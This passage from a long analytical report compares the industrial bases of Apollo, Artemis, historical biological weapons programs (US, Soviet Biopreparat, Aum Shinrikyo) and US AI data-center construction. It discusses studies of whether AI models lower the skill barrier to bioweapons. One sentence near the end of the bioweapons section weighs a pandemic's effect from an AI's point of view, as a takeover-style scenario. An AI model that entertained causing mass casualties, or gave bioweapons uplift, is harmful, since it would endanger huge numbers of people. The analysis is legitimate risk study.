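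The lowest commonly cited figure, $19.4 billion, comes from a table first published in the 1970s. Dreier warns against using it because it leaves out all indirect costs and some direct ones, and it shows no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal year 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961. The Congressional Research Service used this table to compare Apollo with the Manhattan Project, so its total of $98 billion in 2008 dollars is too low. Scaling that total up to match Dreier's figure gives about $130 billion, or almost six times the cost of the Manhattan Project instead of a little over four.

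Sources also disagree about Apollo's share of the economy, mostly because some count Apollo and others count all of NASA. The Congressional Research Service puts Apollo's direct spending in fiscal year 1966, $3.0 billion, at 0.4 percent of national output. NASA as a whole spent nearly $6 billion a year at its peak, about 0.8 percent of an output of roughly $760 billion. Including overhead raises Apollo's share to about 0.5 percent, if overhead was in the same proportion in fiscal year 1966 as over the whole program. That is slightly more than the Manhattan Project's share in 1944.

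Figures for the share of federal spending are also hard to compare. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo* puts NASA at 5.3 percent in 1965, while the Congressional Research Service puts Apollo at 2.2 percent in 1966. The NASA figure implies a federal budget of about $98 billion, but the government spent about $118 billion in 1965, which would make NASA's share 4.4 percent. The 5.3 percent probably uses an older definition of the budget that left out Social Security and other trust funds.

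Apollo's planners predicted its cost much better than the Manhattan Project's did. Apollo's final cost was roughly 30 percent above NASA's first estimates of about $20 billion, while the bomb cost about 13 times its original estimate. James Webb, NASA's administrator from 1961 to 1968, asked for more than he expected to get. NASA's engineers also had a much better idea of what they would have to build than Groves did in 1942.

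### Did 400,000 people work on Apollo?

Popular accounts usually say that 400,000 people worked on Apollo. ClearanceJobs' *How government contractors helped send a man to the moon* (2019) quotes a NASA spokesperson's figures of 33,200 federal employees and 377,000 contractors in the mid-1960s. These figures are sound, but they cover all of NASA, not just Apollo. *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968* (Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt, 1976) lists the agency's estimated workforce each June.

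| June | NASA employees | Contractors' employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10,200 | 36,500 | 46,700 |
| 1962 | 23,700 | 115,500 | 139,200 |
| 1964 | 32,500 | 347,100 | 379,600 |
| 1965 | 34,300 | 376,700 | 411,000 |
| 1966 | 36,000 | 360,000 | 396,000 |
| 1968 | 35,000 | 211,200 | 246,200 |

Human spaceflight, including Gemini, accounted for 69.3 percent of the 1965 total, or about 285,000 people. That fits the figures Albert Siepert, a senior manager at the Kennedy Space Center, gave congressmen in 1969. According to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, he told them that Apollo's employment had risen to 300,000 and then dropped to 153,000 within 18 months. He gave this as the reason for using contractors, since hiring and dismissing so many government employees would have disrupted the civil service. Webb's count for the peak, in Apollo Explorer's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, is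 higher at 433,000, including 10,000 people in universities. It too appears to cover all of NASA.

With their suppliers included, Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4 percent of the American labor force at their peaks. NASA estimated Apollo's peak workforce at almost 300,000, about 21 percent of whom made materials and supplies. The Manhattan Project's peak figure of 125,000 leaves out such workers, which explains much of the difference. With them, the project probably occupied about 250,000 people.

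Apollo and the Manhattan Project needed different kinds of workers. Two-thirds of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce built plants and towns. In 1965 only about 13 percent of NASA's total workforce, some 52,000 people, worked in construction, while about 86,000 were scientists and engineers. Apollo's workforce peaked early. By June 1968, a year before the first landing, NASA and its contractors had shed 40 percent of their people because most of the design and manufacturing was finished.

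The number of companies is much less certain. NASA states that Apollo needed the support of "over 20,000 industrial firms and universities", and many writers turn this into 20,000 contractors. American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* counts just over 500 contractors on Apollo. The larger number is plausible if it includes every firm that sold parts or services at any level. However, nobody seems to have published a list, and journalists in the 1960s used the same figure for NASA's entire program. The larger number is best understood as a rough count of suppliers, most of which can only have done a little work for Apollo.

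### How the Saturn V contracts worked

The Saturn V cost $6.6 billion, about a quarter of Apollo's total. NASA divided the rocket among a few prime contractors, all of which had already worked on missiles or rocket aircraft. They dealt with the agency directly and hired their own subcontractors.

| Part of the Saturn V | Prime contractor | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Boeing | Minuteman missile |
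| Second stage | North American Aviation | X-15 rocket plane |
| Third stage | Douglas Aircraft | Thor missile |
| Engines | Rocketdyne, a division of North American | Engines for the Atlas, Thor and Jupiter missiles |
| Instrument unit, which steered the rocket | IBM | Computers for the Titan II missile |

NASA's engineers wrote the specifications, and the agency judged companies' proposals on design, cost, technical skill and management. NASA usually agreed to pay the winner's costs plus a fixed fee, much as the Army had paid DuPont at Hanford, because nobody could price such unfamiliar work in advance. More than 250 subcontractors supplied parts for the rocket. The Apollo command and service modules, which carried the crew to the Moon and back, had a similar network of subcontractors. NASA's *CSM Subcontractors* records that North American passed on more than $1 billion to other firms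 for Apollo, over a quarter of what NASA spent on those modules.

NASA's procurement actions show how quickly the network grew. They rose from about 44,000 in fiscal year 1960 to 296,000 in 1965, and peaked at 318,000 in 1966. These figures cover the whole agency and include purchase orders and changes to existing agreements as well as new contracts, so one troubled contract might produce dozens of actions. The value of the actions grew faster than their number, from $337 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965. Small businesses received 64 percent of the actions that went to companies between 1960 and 1968, but only 7 percent of the money. California received over 43 percent of the value of NASA's main contracts from 1961 to 1968.

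NASA needed its own experts to check work it no longer did itself. North American built the second stages at Seal Beach, California, and shipped them to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama for testing. The center's director was Wernher von Braun, who had led the V-2's designers in Germany. When faults appeared, his engineers began taking every stage apart to inspect it, which nearly stopped production. Webb told them they had to trust American industry. One of the engineers then produced a rag they had found inside the hardware. NASA compromised with the "10 percent rule", which reserved a tenth of its funding for keeping enough expertise in-house to check its contractors.

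General Samuel Phillips, who had managed the Minuteman missile program for the Air Force, directed Apollo from NASA's headquarters. His office controlled design, purchasing, testing and schedules across all the centers and contractors. He worked on the principle that cost, schedule and reliability depend on one another. Kennedy had fixed the schedule, and the astronauts' safety required high reliability, so the cost had to rise.

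### What Apollo inherited

Apollo spent a much smaller share of its money on new plants than the Manhattan Project did. Construction took about 8 percent of NASA's spending from 1959 to 1968, while plant took 73 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget. The categories don't match exactly, but the shares differ mainly because aircraft and missile makers already had most of the factories and machinery Apollo needed, whereas nobody owned a uranium enrichment plant in 1942.

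NASA started in 1958 with the 8,000 employees of an older aeronautics agency and three established laboratories. It soon took over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, about 200 people from a Navy satellite project and some 5,000 from the Army's missile agency, including von Braun's team. According to American Spacecraft's *Managing Saturn*, von Braun traced the team's work to a rocket field outside Berlin in 1930. When Kennedy chose the Moon as a goal, some of the team had been building rockets for three decades.

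The Army also handed the Saturn rocket project to NASA. Army engineers had been working on the Saturn I since 1958, and the first one flew in October 1961, five months after Kennedy asked Congress to fund a Moon landing. NASA had considered a crewed landing as early as 1959 and was studying designs in 1960, so it could tell Kennedy quickly that the idea was feasible. Cockrell and Wyman's *Paving the way* traces some of the research behind Apollo to the end of the Second World War.

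The most important hardware Apollo inherited was the F-1 engine. Five of them powered the Saturn V's first stage, each producing about 1.5 million pounds of thrust. Rocketdyne began studying an engine of this size for the Air Force in the mid-1950s, before there was a rocket to use it. NASA took over the project and signed a development contract in January 1959. Rocketdyne still spent years fixing an instability in the burning fuel that could destroy the engine in a fraction of a second, and the F-1 did not fly until November 1967.

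Apollo's guidance system grew out of the one for Polaris, the Navy's submarine-launched missile. The Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed the Polaris system, which fit a small computer and precise gyroscopes into a narrow missile. In August 1961, less than three months after Kennedy's speech, NASA gave the laboratory the first major Apollo contract. The Apollo system was much more capable, but its designers had already solved a smaller version of the problem for Polaris.

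Apollo also reused existing facilities. Boeing assembled the Saturn V's first stages at Michoud, a plant near New Orleans that the government had built during the Second World War. Rocketdyne fired early F-1 engines on Air Force test stands in the California desert, and the Army's stands in Alabama served the first Saturns. But NASA had to build the largest facilities itself. During its first decade, it spent $898 million on construction at the Kennedy Space Center and $266 million on a site in Mississippi for testing complete rocket stages.

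Dreier's $25.8 billion includes work on the Saturn rockets from before Apollo officially started, but none of the earlier military spending on the Atlas, Thor, Minuteman and Polaris programs, which trained the engineers and equipped their employers. The Manhattan Project could draw on DuPont and the Columbia River dams, but the industry Apollo inherited was already doing work much closer to what the program needed.

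### How much longer Apollo would have taken without this base

Apollo took eight years and two months from Kennedy's speech to the first landing. The F-1 engine gives one way to estimate how much time Apollo saved by building on earlier work, because the Saturn V needed it and first flew only 20 months before the landing. NASA signed the engine contract with Rocketdyne 28 months before the speech. If Rocketdyne had started at the time of the speech instead, and everything else had waited for the engine, the first landing would have slipped to late 1971. Without the Air Force's earlier studies as well, it would have slipped to about 1975, but this probably overstates the delay, since those studies had small budgets and Apollo could have paid for faster work.

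Losing the missile industry would have been much worse. The Atlas, the first American intercontinental missile, took about five years from full-scale development to service in 1959, even with the highest national priority. Without that experience, Apollo's engineers would have had to learn how to build, steer and track large rockets before they could finish designing the Saturn V. Some of this work could have gone on alongside work on the F-1 engine. A total delay of five to ten years is a reasonable guess, which would put the landing between the mid-1970s and about 1980.

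The Soviet Moon program offers some support for this. The Soviet Union had an excellent missile industry but no engine as large as the F-1, so the first stage of its N1 Moon rocket used 30 smaller ones. Its builders also had no stand for test-firing the complete first stage. The N1 was launched four times between 1969 and 1972 and failed each time. Smaller budgets and rivalry between Soviet designers also contributed to the program's failure.

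A delay of that length might have ended Apollo. Its spending peaked in 1966 and then fell quickly, and Webb had had little success in committing Congress and the president to long-term funding. The inherited base let NASA do the expensive work while politicians still wanted to pay for it.

### Apollo's orders for integrated circuits

Apollo also enlarged the integrated circuit industry, which later projects would use. An integrated circuit puts several electronic components on one piece of silicon. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959 without NASA's help, but the first commercial versions were expensive and few customers trusted them. MIT's engineers chose integrated circuits for the Apollo guidance computer because they saved weight and space.

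According to a widely repeated estimate, the Apollo computer used about 60 percent of all the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1963. The industry was still tiny, with sales of about $16 million that year. MIT's engineers tested the circuits severely and returned bad batches, which pushed manufacturers to find out why circuits failed. The average price of an integrated circuit fell from about $50 in 1962 to a little over $2 in 1968, when the industry's sales exceeded $300 million.

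The Air Force deserves at least as much credit for this growth, because its Minuteman II missile program soon bought more integrated circuits than Apollo did. Commercial computer makers would probably have adopted integrated circuits eventually, since the circuits were smaller and potentially cheaper than the alternatives. Apollo and Minuteman II mainly gave circuit manufacturers large orders several years before private customers were ready to place them.

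### Artemis and the effects of disuse

The Apollo organization broke up after the last landing, in December 1972. NASA had stopped ordering Saturn V rockets in 1968, and the last one to fly launched the Skylab space station in 1973. NASA's workforce, including contractors, fell to about 150,000 by 1971 and 126,000 by 1974. The Artemis program, NASA's current attempt to return people to the Moon, gives some idea of how well such an industrial base survives after its original purpose is gone.

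Artemis has not yet landed anyone on the Moon. In February 2026 NASA turned Artemis III, which was to be the program's first landing, into a test flight (Aerospace America, *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III*, 2026). NASA now plans to send four astronauts into low Earth orbit in 2027 to test systems and procedures needed for a landing, including docking with commercial lunar landers (NASA, 2026). The landing is due in 2028. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026) reports that NASA will wait for test results before choosing between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin. The agency is working with companies to speed up the landers' development (Beckinger, *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*, 2026).

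Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, sets the two programs side by side.

| | Apollo | Artemis |
|---|---|---|
| Political decision to first landing | 1961–69 | 2017–28 (planned) |
| Cost to first landing (2025 dollars) | about $290 billion | about $105 billion (projected) |
| Annual spending (2025 dollars) | about $42 billion at the peak | about $6 billion on average |
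| NASA employees | nearly 35,000 in 1964 | about 14,000 in 2026 |

If Artemis keeps to its schedule, it will take about three years longer than Apollo but cost little more than a third as much. This comparison somewhat favors Artemis, because its figures start in 2017 and leave out earlier spending on its Orion spacecraft, which NASA began in 2006. Artemis also has more ambitious long-term goals, including a lunar base.

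Apollo's buildings are still in use. Boeing makes the main stage of the Artemis rocket at Michoud, NASA test-fired the first one in Mississippi, and workers assemble the rockets in the Florida building once used for the Saturn V. Much of the tacit knowledge is gone, however. When NASA engineers took apart an old F-1 engine and fired part of it in 2013, they had the original drawings, but these did not record all the adjustments that welders and machinists had made to each engine by hand. NASA still owned several F-1s, so it had examples to study, but it could not simply have ordered more.

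Other skills survived because customers kept paying for them. The Artemis rocket uses main engines from the Space Shuttle, which flew until 2011, and satellite and space station contracts kept other rocket and capsule makers in business. SpaceX, founded in 2002, has since flown a rocket more powerful than the Saturn V. Crewed lunar landers had no such customers, and none has carried people since Grumman's last lunar module flew in 1972. The lander is now among the main things delaying Artemis.

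Dreier attributes the slow return to the Moon more to flat funding than to disuse, because NASA never received the early surge of money that let Apollo's engineers work on their hardest problems all at once. NASA also lost about a fifth of its employees in 2025, and nearly half of those who remain say their teams have become worse at meeting deadlines. Because the United States still has a large aerospace industry, it could probably have returned to the Moon well before 2028 with Apollo's budget, but it would still have had to design a new lander and train people to build it.

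## Biological weapons programs from Biopreparat to Aum Shinrikyo

Biological weapons use microorganisms or natural poisons to cause disease. They are the main candidate for a powerful weapon with a small industrial base, because microorganisms multiply on their own, whereas Oak Ridge had to separate every gram of uranium-235 in enormous plants. As many as 23 states may have had biological weapons programs over the past century, most of them small and unsophisticated. The major exception was the Soviet program, which employed about half as many people as the Manhattan Project did at its peak.

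### The American program

The US Army set up its main biological weapons center in 1943 at Camp Detrick, a small airfield in Maryland. At its wartime peak the program employed about 3,900 people, roughly 3 percent of the Manhattan Project's peak workforce. A separate agency arranged secret research at 28 universities.

The Army also built a factory near Terre Haute, Indiana, but the war ended before the factory produced any weapons. Pfizer later leased it to make antibiotics. A biological weapons program can take much of its industrial base from medicine and food production, which use similar buildings and equipment.

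President Nixon ended the American program on November 25, 1969. The Army destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and some of its laboratories became cancer research centers. Officials said the weapons were not militarily useful, which left the impression that the program had failed. Christopher Davis disputes this in *Nuclear Blindness* (1999), maintaining that the program had produced usable weapons. Both views can be right, since a weapon could work and still add little to a large nuclear arsenal. Some of Nixon's advisers also feared that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction. They evidently thought such a weapon would not need an industrial base like America's.

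### Biopreparat and the Soviet program

The Soviet Union instead expanded its program, which dated from 1928 but had stagnated by the late 1960s, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. The Communist Party leadership approved the massive expansion at the end of 1971 to exploit new discoveries in molecular biology. A few months later the Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. The program violated the treaty from the day it took effect in 1975, as Leitenberg (2014) points out in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas also wrote the most detailed history of the program together.

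Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, an organization founded in 1973 that officially ran civilian biotechnology. The Ministry of Defense funded it, and a general led it. The staff estimates in this table come from Davis.

| Part of the program | Main sites | Estimated peak staff |
|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | Institutes at Obolensk, Lyubuchany, Leningrad and near Novosibirsk; a plant at Stepnogorsk | At least 50,000 |
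| Ministry of Defense | Institutes at Kirov, Sverdlovsk and Zagorsk; a test site on an island in the Aral Sea | About 15,000 |
| Ministry of Agriculture | An institute at Gvardeyskiy and others | No estimate |
| Ministry of Health | Institutes at Saratov, Rostov and elsewhere, mostly doing defensive work | No estimate |

The two estimates add up to 65,000, which is also the total for the whole effort in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book. This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because the Russian military has never opened its records, so neither figure can come from a full personnel count. The totals also include support staff, and some of Biopreparat's sites were only workshops and garages. Davis counts 52 sites in Biopreparat alone, while Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production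 facilities in all four parts of the program.

Davis estimates that Biopreparat cost at least 1.5 billion rubles in its first 15 years, or about 100 million a year. That looks too low, unless Biopreparat had far fewer than 50,000 employees for most of that time. The average Soviet worker earned roughly 2,000 rubles a year around 1980, so wages for 50,000 people would have used up the entire 100 million, with nothing left for buildings or equipment. Even 1 billion rubles a year would have been less than 0.2 percent of Soviet output, compared with roughly 0.6 percent for the atomic project in the late 1940s.

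### Factories that waited for a war

The Soviet Union planned to make most of its biological weapons only when a major war seemed near. Leitenberg counts at least seven or eight standby factories, which together could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of an order. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) counts six in Biopreparat alone.

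The best-documented facility is Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, where construction began in 1982. It had 25 buildings on about two square kilometers (500 acres). Its staff grew from 350 in 1984 to about 800 in 1991, including about 100 researchers. Y-12 at Oak Ridge employed 22,000 people on a site less than twice as large.

The Stepnogorsk weapons plant was small partly because Progress, the civilian biotechnology plant it stood behind, supplied its electricity and heat. Builders and specialists also came from Progress and from the nearby town, which already served the nuclear industry. The weapons plant's staff figures do not include this existing support.

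The plant never went into full production. After the Soviet collapse, its managers tried to make civilian goods, but NTI's *Joint Stock Company "Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center"* reports that the cost of the buildings, energy and large workforce made the products too expensive to sell. American partners put in $5.8 million, but that venture also failed. Although biological weapons plants can use some of the same equipment as ordinary industry, this one was evidently poorly suited to making drugs.

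Civilian cover worked much better as a disguise. Biopreparat made real vaccines and medicines, although Davis puts civilian work at not much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. That share is hard to reconcile with Biopreparat's large role in supplying Soviet medicines, and may fit the weapons institutes better than the whole network. The government guarded the program even more closely than its nuclear weapons, and Zilinskas thinks only a few members of the General Staff knew of the planned expansion.

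Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program, especially after an accident at the Sverdlovsk institute in 1979 killed about 70 people, which Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. But they did not learn how large the program was until the director of one of its institutes defected in 1989. American intelligence had at least known that the Soviet atomic project existed. The biological program stayed largely hidden for 17 years despite having tens of thousands of employees, so a large workforce does not by itself reveal a program.

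### What the Soviet Union got for its effort

By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 biological agents along with the means to use them. According to Leitenberg, however, its stockpiles still consisted entirely of the older types that the expansion, begun almost two decades earlier, was meant to replace.

Leitenberg and Davis disagree about how far the weapons could reach. Davis wrote in 1999 that some were ready for an intercontinental attack before 1985. Leitenberg wrote 15 years later, after interviewing many former participants, and found no evidence of this. He concludes that the Soviet military could not have struck any part of the United States except Alaska, and that its targets must have been in Europe and China. His account is more reliable because he had later testimony and party documents that reached researchers in 2006.

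### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious sect whose leader, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalyptic war. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and reportedly many more in Russia. Estimates of its wealth run as high as $1 billion, although much of that was land and other property. In *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*, Bleek describes the sect's biological program as the most extensive found outside a government.

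The best evidence about Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons program comes from a 2011 study led by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy. His team interviewed important members of the sect, some of them on death row, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. Seiichi Endo, a former graduate student in biology at Kyoto University, ran the biological work with a small group, using laboratories and equipment the sect gave him. The sect attempted several attacks between 1990 and 1995, but nobody is known to have fallen ill from any of them. When neighbors of its Tokyo building complained of foul smells in 1993, the sect refused to let officials inspect the building, and the officials did not insist.

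Aum had more success with chemical weapons. Masami Tsuchiya, a trained organic chemist, led that work. The sect reportedly spent about $30 million on its chemical program, much of it on a factory at its compound near Mount Fuji. The factory never worked as planned, but Tsuchiya's team made smaller amounts of the nerve agent sarin in laboratories.

Aum released sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. On March 20, 1995, it attacked the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. The injury count includes everyone who went to a hospital. Doctors judged only about 1,000 of them to be moderately or seriously affected, and many of the others had no signs of exposure.

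Danzig thought the sect's chemical and biological programs had different results because they needed different kinds of skill. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that biological work requires a "hands-on feel", while a properly trained chemist can "follow the recipe". Chance also played a part, since the sect recruited a better chemist than biologist. With only one such group to study, nobody can separate the two explanations.

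The Tokyo attack led several prominent Americans to predict that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) revisits these forecasts roughly 25 years later, when no such event had happened. In the deadliest biological attack since 1995, someone mailed anthrax to American journalists and senators in the autumn of 2001, killing five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, although a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone did not prove it. If the FBI was right, one experienced employee with access to a government laboratory did more harm than Aum's biological program.

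### Skill and organization as the bottleneck

This pattern fits the findings of the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she studied the American and Soviet programs and found that collecting the right information and experts was not enough for success. Her 2014 book with the same main title extends the argument to other states and terrorist groups, and draws on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists.

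She argues that working with living organisms, which makes biology look easy, also makes it unpredictable, because organisms respond to their surroundings and to the way people handle them. Written instructions can't cover everything that might go wrong, so workers have to rely on tacit knowledge, which they usually learn from one another. A program therefore needs specialists who stay for years, work closely together and can admit mistakes. In many weapons programs, secrecy kept staff apart and fear discouraged honest reports. In her account, results rarely matched the investment, even when it was large.

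Stepnogorsk offers some support for this. The Soviet military had already done the relevant work at Sverdlovsk and could have sent the documents. Instead it moved core specialists and equipment to Stepnogorsk between 1984 and 1987, and the new team did not finish its main weapon until 1988. Jacques Hymans makes a similar argument about management in nuclear programs, but a nuclear program also has to build an enrichment plant or a reactor. A biological program can buy most of its equipment, so skill and organization account for more of the difficulty.

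*Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (2016), a review of the book, welcomes it as a correction to exaggerated claims that any government or terrorist group could easily make biological weapons. Iraq doesn't fit the book's argument well, though. Its biologists began work at a chemical weapons complex in 1984, built a factory in 1988 partly with equipment from civilian plants, and had weapons deployed by the end of 1990. Iraq's much larger nuclear program, which had the same rulers and the same habits of secrecy, never produced a bomb. Nobody used the biological weapons, so their quality is uncertain, but Iraq plainly got much further with biology for much less industrial effort.

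### Does AI lower the skill barrier?

If skill is the main obstacle, a technology that supplies expertise should matter more for biological weapons than for nuclear ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted this in early 2024, arguing that AI does not remove the barrier because new tools create problems that take new expertise to solve (summarized in George Mason University, 2024). Her argument fits specialized software that a scientist has to learn to operate, but it applies less well to a general assistant that can explain its answers and help a beginner work out what went wrong.

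Later evaluations have reached different conclusions. In 2025 the research group SecureBio and its collaborators reported that a leading AI model outscored most expert virologists on written questions about practical laboratory problems. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out, based on its tests, that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training. OpenAI took similar precautions with a new model in July.

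A controlled trial published in early 2026 by Active Site, a nonprofit, had less alarming results. Beginners attempted harmless laboratory work, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Those with AI models were not significantly more likely to complete the full set of core tasks, although the models seemed to help with some individual steps. The trial is better evidence about beginners than a written test because it measured practical work, but it is out of date, since it used models from mid-2025 and newer ones are far more capable.

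AI has probably begun to lower the skill barrier, but it can't yet replace laboratory practice. It may also reduce the need for organization. Soviet managers had to bring many specialists together and persuade them to share what they knew, while a small group could put all its questions to one AI system. Aum kept trying for years without understanding why its attacks failed, and a competent adviser might have explained why. AI companies try to prevent their models from giving such help by training them to refuse these requests and by blocking dangerous answers. Even with unrestricted advice, a group would have to do the physical work and wait for the results.

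### Destructive or decisive?

None of these programs produced a decisive technology. The Soviet Union came closest to a monopoly, with by far the world's largest program for two decades after the United States gave up its own, but it got no visible benefit. It could not threaten anyone with weapons whose existence it denied, and it collapsed in 1991 with much of the program intact. Leitenberg still asks what Soviet leaders meant to do with the weapons, and against whom. Even some officers in the Ministry of Defense thought the growing nuclear arsenal had made them unnecessary. American nuclear forces could still have retaliated after a surprise biological attack, since disease takes time to act and submarine crews at sea would have escaped infection.

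Disease is also hard to confine to an enemy. In 1937 a Soviet researcher unknowingly infected himself with plague and traveled to Moscow, where he infected two other people. All three died. Japan's Unit 731, which had about 3,000 staff at its main base in occupied China, used biological weapons against Chinese soldiers and civilians during the Second World War. Some historians put Chinese deaths in the hundreds of thousands, though records are poor. The attacks did not defeat China, and one captured Japanese soldier reported that a 1942 campaign had killed more than 1,700 of Japan's own troops.

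Davis would call this reasoning "nuclear blindness", his term for the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. He is right that a contagious disease could kill more people than many nuclear weapons. But the 1918 influenza pandemic killed tens of millions, including soldiers on both sides of the First World War, without deciding who won. To gain from a contagious weapon, a state would have to protect its own population first, which would require a large drug industry and a vaccination campaign that other governments would almost certainly notice.

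A sect that wanted the world to end would not need this protection, so the small industrial base needed for biological weapons is more worrying for terrorism than for conquest. An AI would not catch the disease, but as long as it depended on people to run power stations and chip factories, where much of the skill is also unwritten, a pandemic would destroy the industrial base that kept it running.

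## The construction of AI data centers

AI models are trained and run in data centers, which are large buildings full of computers. The United States now invests a larger share of its national output in building data centers for AI than it did in the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Private companies pay for most of this construction.

### Investment and share of output

In November 2025, Epoch AI (2025) estimated that investment in AI data centers could exceed $300 billion by the end of the year, or about 1 percent of US output. It compared this with peaks of 0.4 percent for the Manhattan Project and 0.8 percent for Apollo, although the Apollo figure covers all of NASA. Epoch AI did not specify whether the $300 billion was one year's spending or the total so far, which makes the estimate hard to interpret.

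Juniewicz (2026) found in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* that AI-related investment was about 0.8 percent of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice the Manhattan Project's peak share. Investment in all computing infrastructure was about 1.5 percent, up from an average of 0.7 percent between 2015 and 2022. Epoch AI estimated the AI share mostly from government statistics, by attributing to AI any spending on computers above the earlier trend. This method may count some ordinary office computers as AI, or miss some AI spending if companies have cut back on other computers.

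Spending has risen quickly since then. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026 and expect to invest $720 billion to $740 billion over the year. Chang (2026) calculates in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that the annual total is nearly three times that of two years earlier. At that rate, the four companies spend the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project, about $33 billion, every two and a half weeks.

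The companies' combined budget equals about 2.3 percent of US output, but that figure includes data centers abroad, Amazon's warehouses and computers not used for AI. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the companies invested almost 60 percent more in the third quarter than in the first. If AI investment within the United States grew as fast, it reached about 1.2 percent of output by the third quarter.

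### Stargate Abilene

Stargate Abilene is a data center in Texas that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts its cost at $32 billion and its construction time at around two years. The data center needs about 1 gigawatt of power, roughly what Seattle uses on average.

| | Oak Ridge | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in today's dollars | about $20 billion | $32 billion |
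| Cost as a share of one year's US output | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Power supply | 310 MW | about 1,000 MW |
| Construction workers | 46,600 at the peak | about 3,000 in July 2025 |

After inflation, this one data center costs about as much as the entire Manhattan Project, but in a much larger economy.

Abilene needs relatively few construction workers because most of the money buys equipment made elsewhere. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that servers and networking made up about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Abilene's workforce does not include the people who make its chips, turbines and transformers, just as the Manhattan Project's employment records left out most of its suppliers' workers.

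American AI data centers used about 5 gigawatts in late 2025, and Epoch AI expected them to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. If each additional gigawatt takes 3,000 people two years to build, as at Abilene, construction would require roughly 45,000 to 75,000 workers on site at a time nationwide. This estimate could be too low, since Abilene may have had more workers at other times. The Manhattan Project's construction force peaked at about 90,000, when the American labor force was less than half its present size.

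Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest center's power capacity has doubled every ten months. Computing capacity has grown faster than power capacity because newer chips do more computation with the same amount of electricity.

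### Electricity and other shortages

The world's data centers, including those that do not run AI, used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Oak Ridge at its peak rate used about 2.4 terawatt-hours (2.4 billion kilowatt-hours) a year. In November 2026 the agency projected that data centers would use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

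Data centers use about 200 times as much electricity as Oak Ridge did, but the world now generates far more. By late 2025, American AI data centers were using about the same share of the country's electricity as Oak Ridge had, 0.9 percent, and Epoch AI expected them to need about 5 percent by late 2027.

A lack of equipment may limit this growth more than a lack of money. Gas turbine orders rose 70 percent in 2025, and the IEA expects a shortage of the memory used in AI chips to last until at least the end of 2027. Slow grid connections have led American developers to plan their own gas power stations. To be reliable, these stations need 30 to 70 percent more capacity than the data center's demand, so they require even more turbines. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) describes such problems as "real-world speed bumps". In October 2026 Microsoft cut its investment forecast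 for the year by $5 billion because other companies delivered computing capacity late.

Many announced projects may never open. According to Eastmoney, a Chinese financial news site, the IEA calculated that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about as much as Britain's peak demand.

### What a national AI project could buy

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated what the US government could achieve by pooling the country's AI resources. They measured the result in operations, the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 of them. The calculation has three steps:

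1. NASA's peak share of output, 0.8 percent, would be $244 billion a year today. The Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent would be $122 billion.
2. The project spends 80 percent of the larger budget on chips for three years, and each year a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power.
3. All the chips then train one model for 100 days at 40 percent of their theoretical speed.

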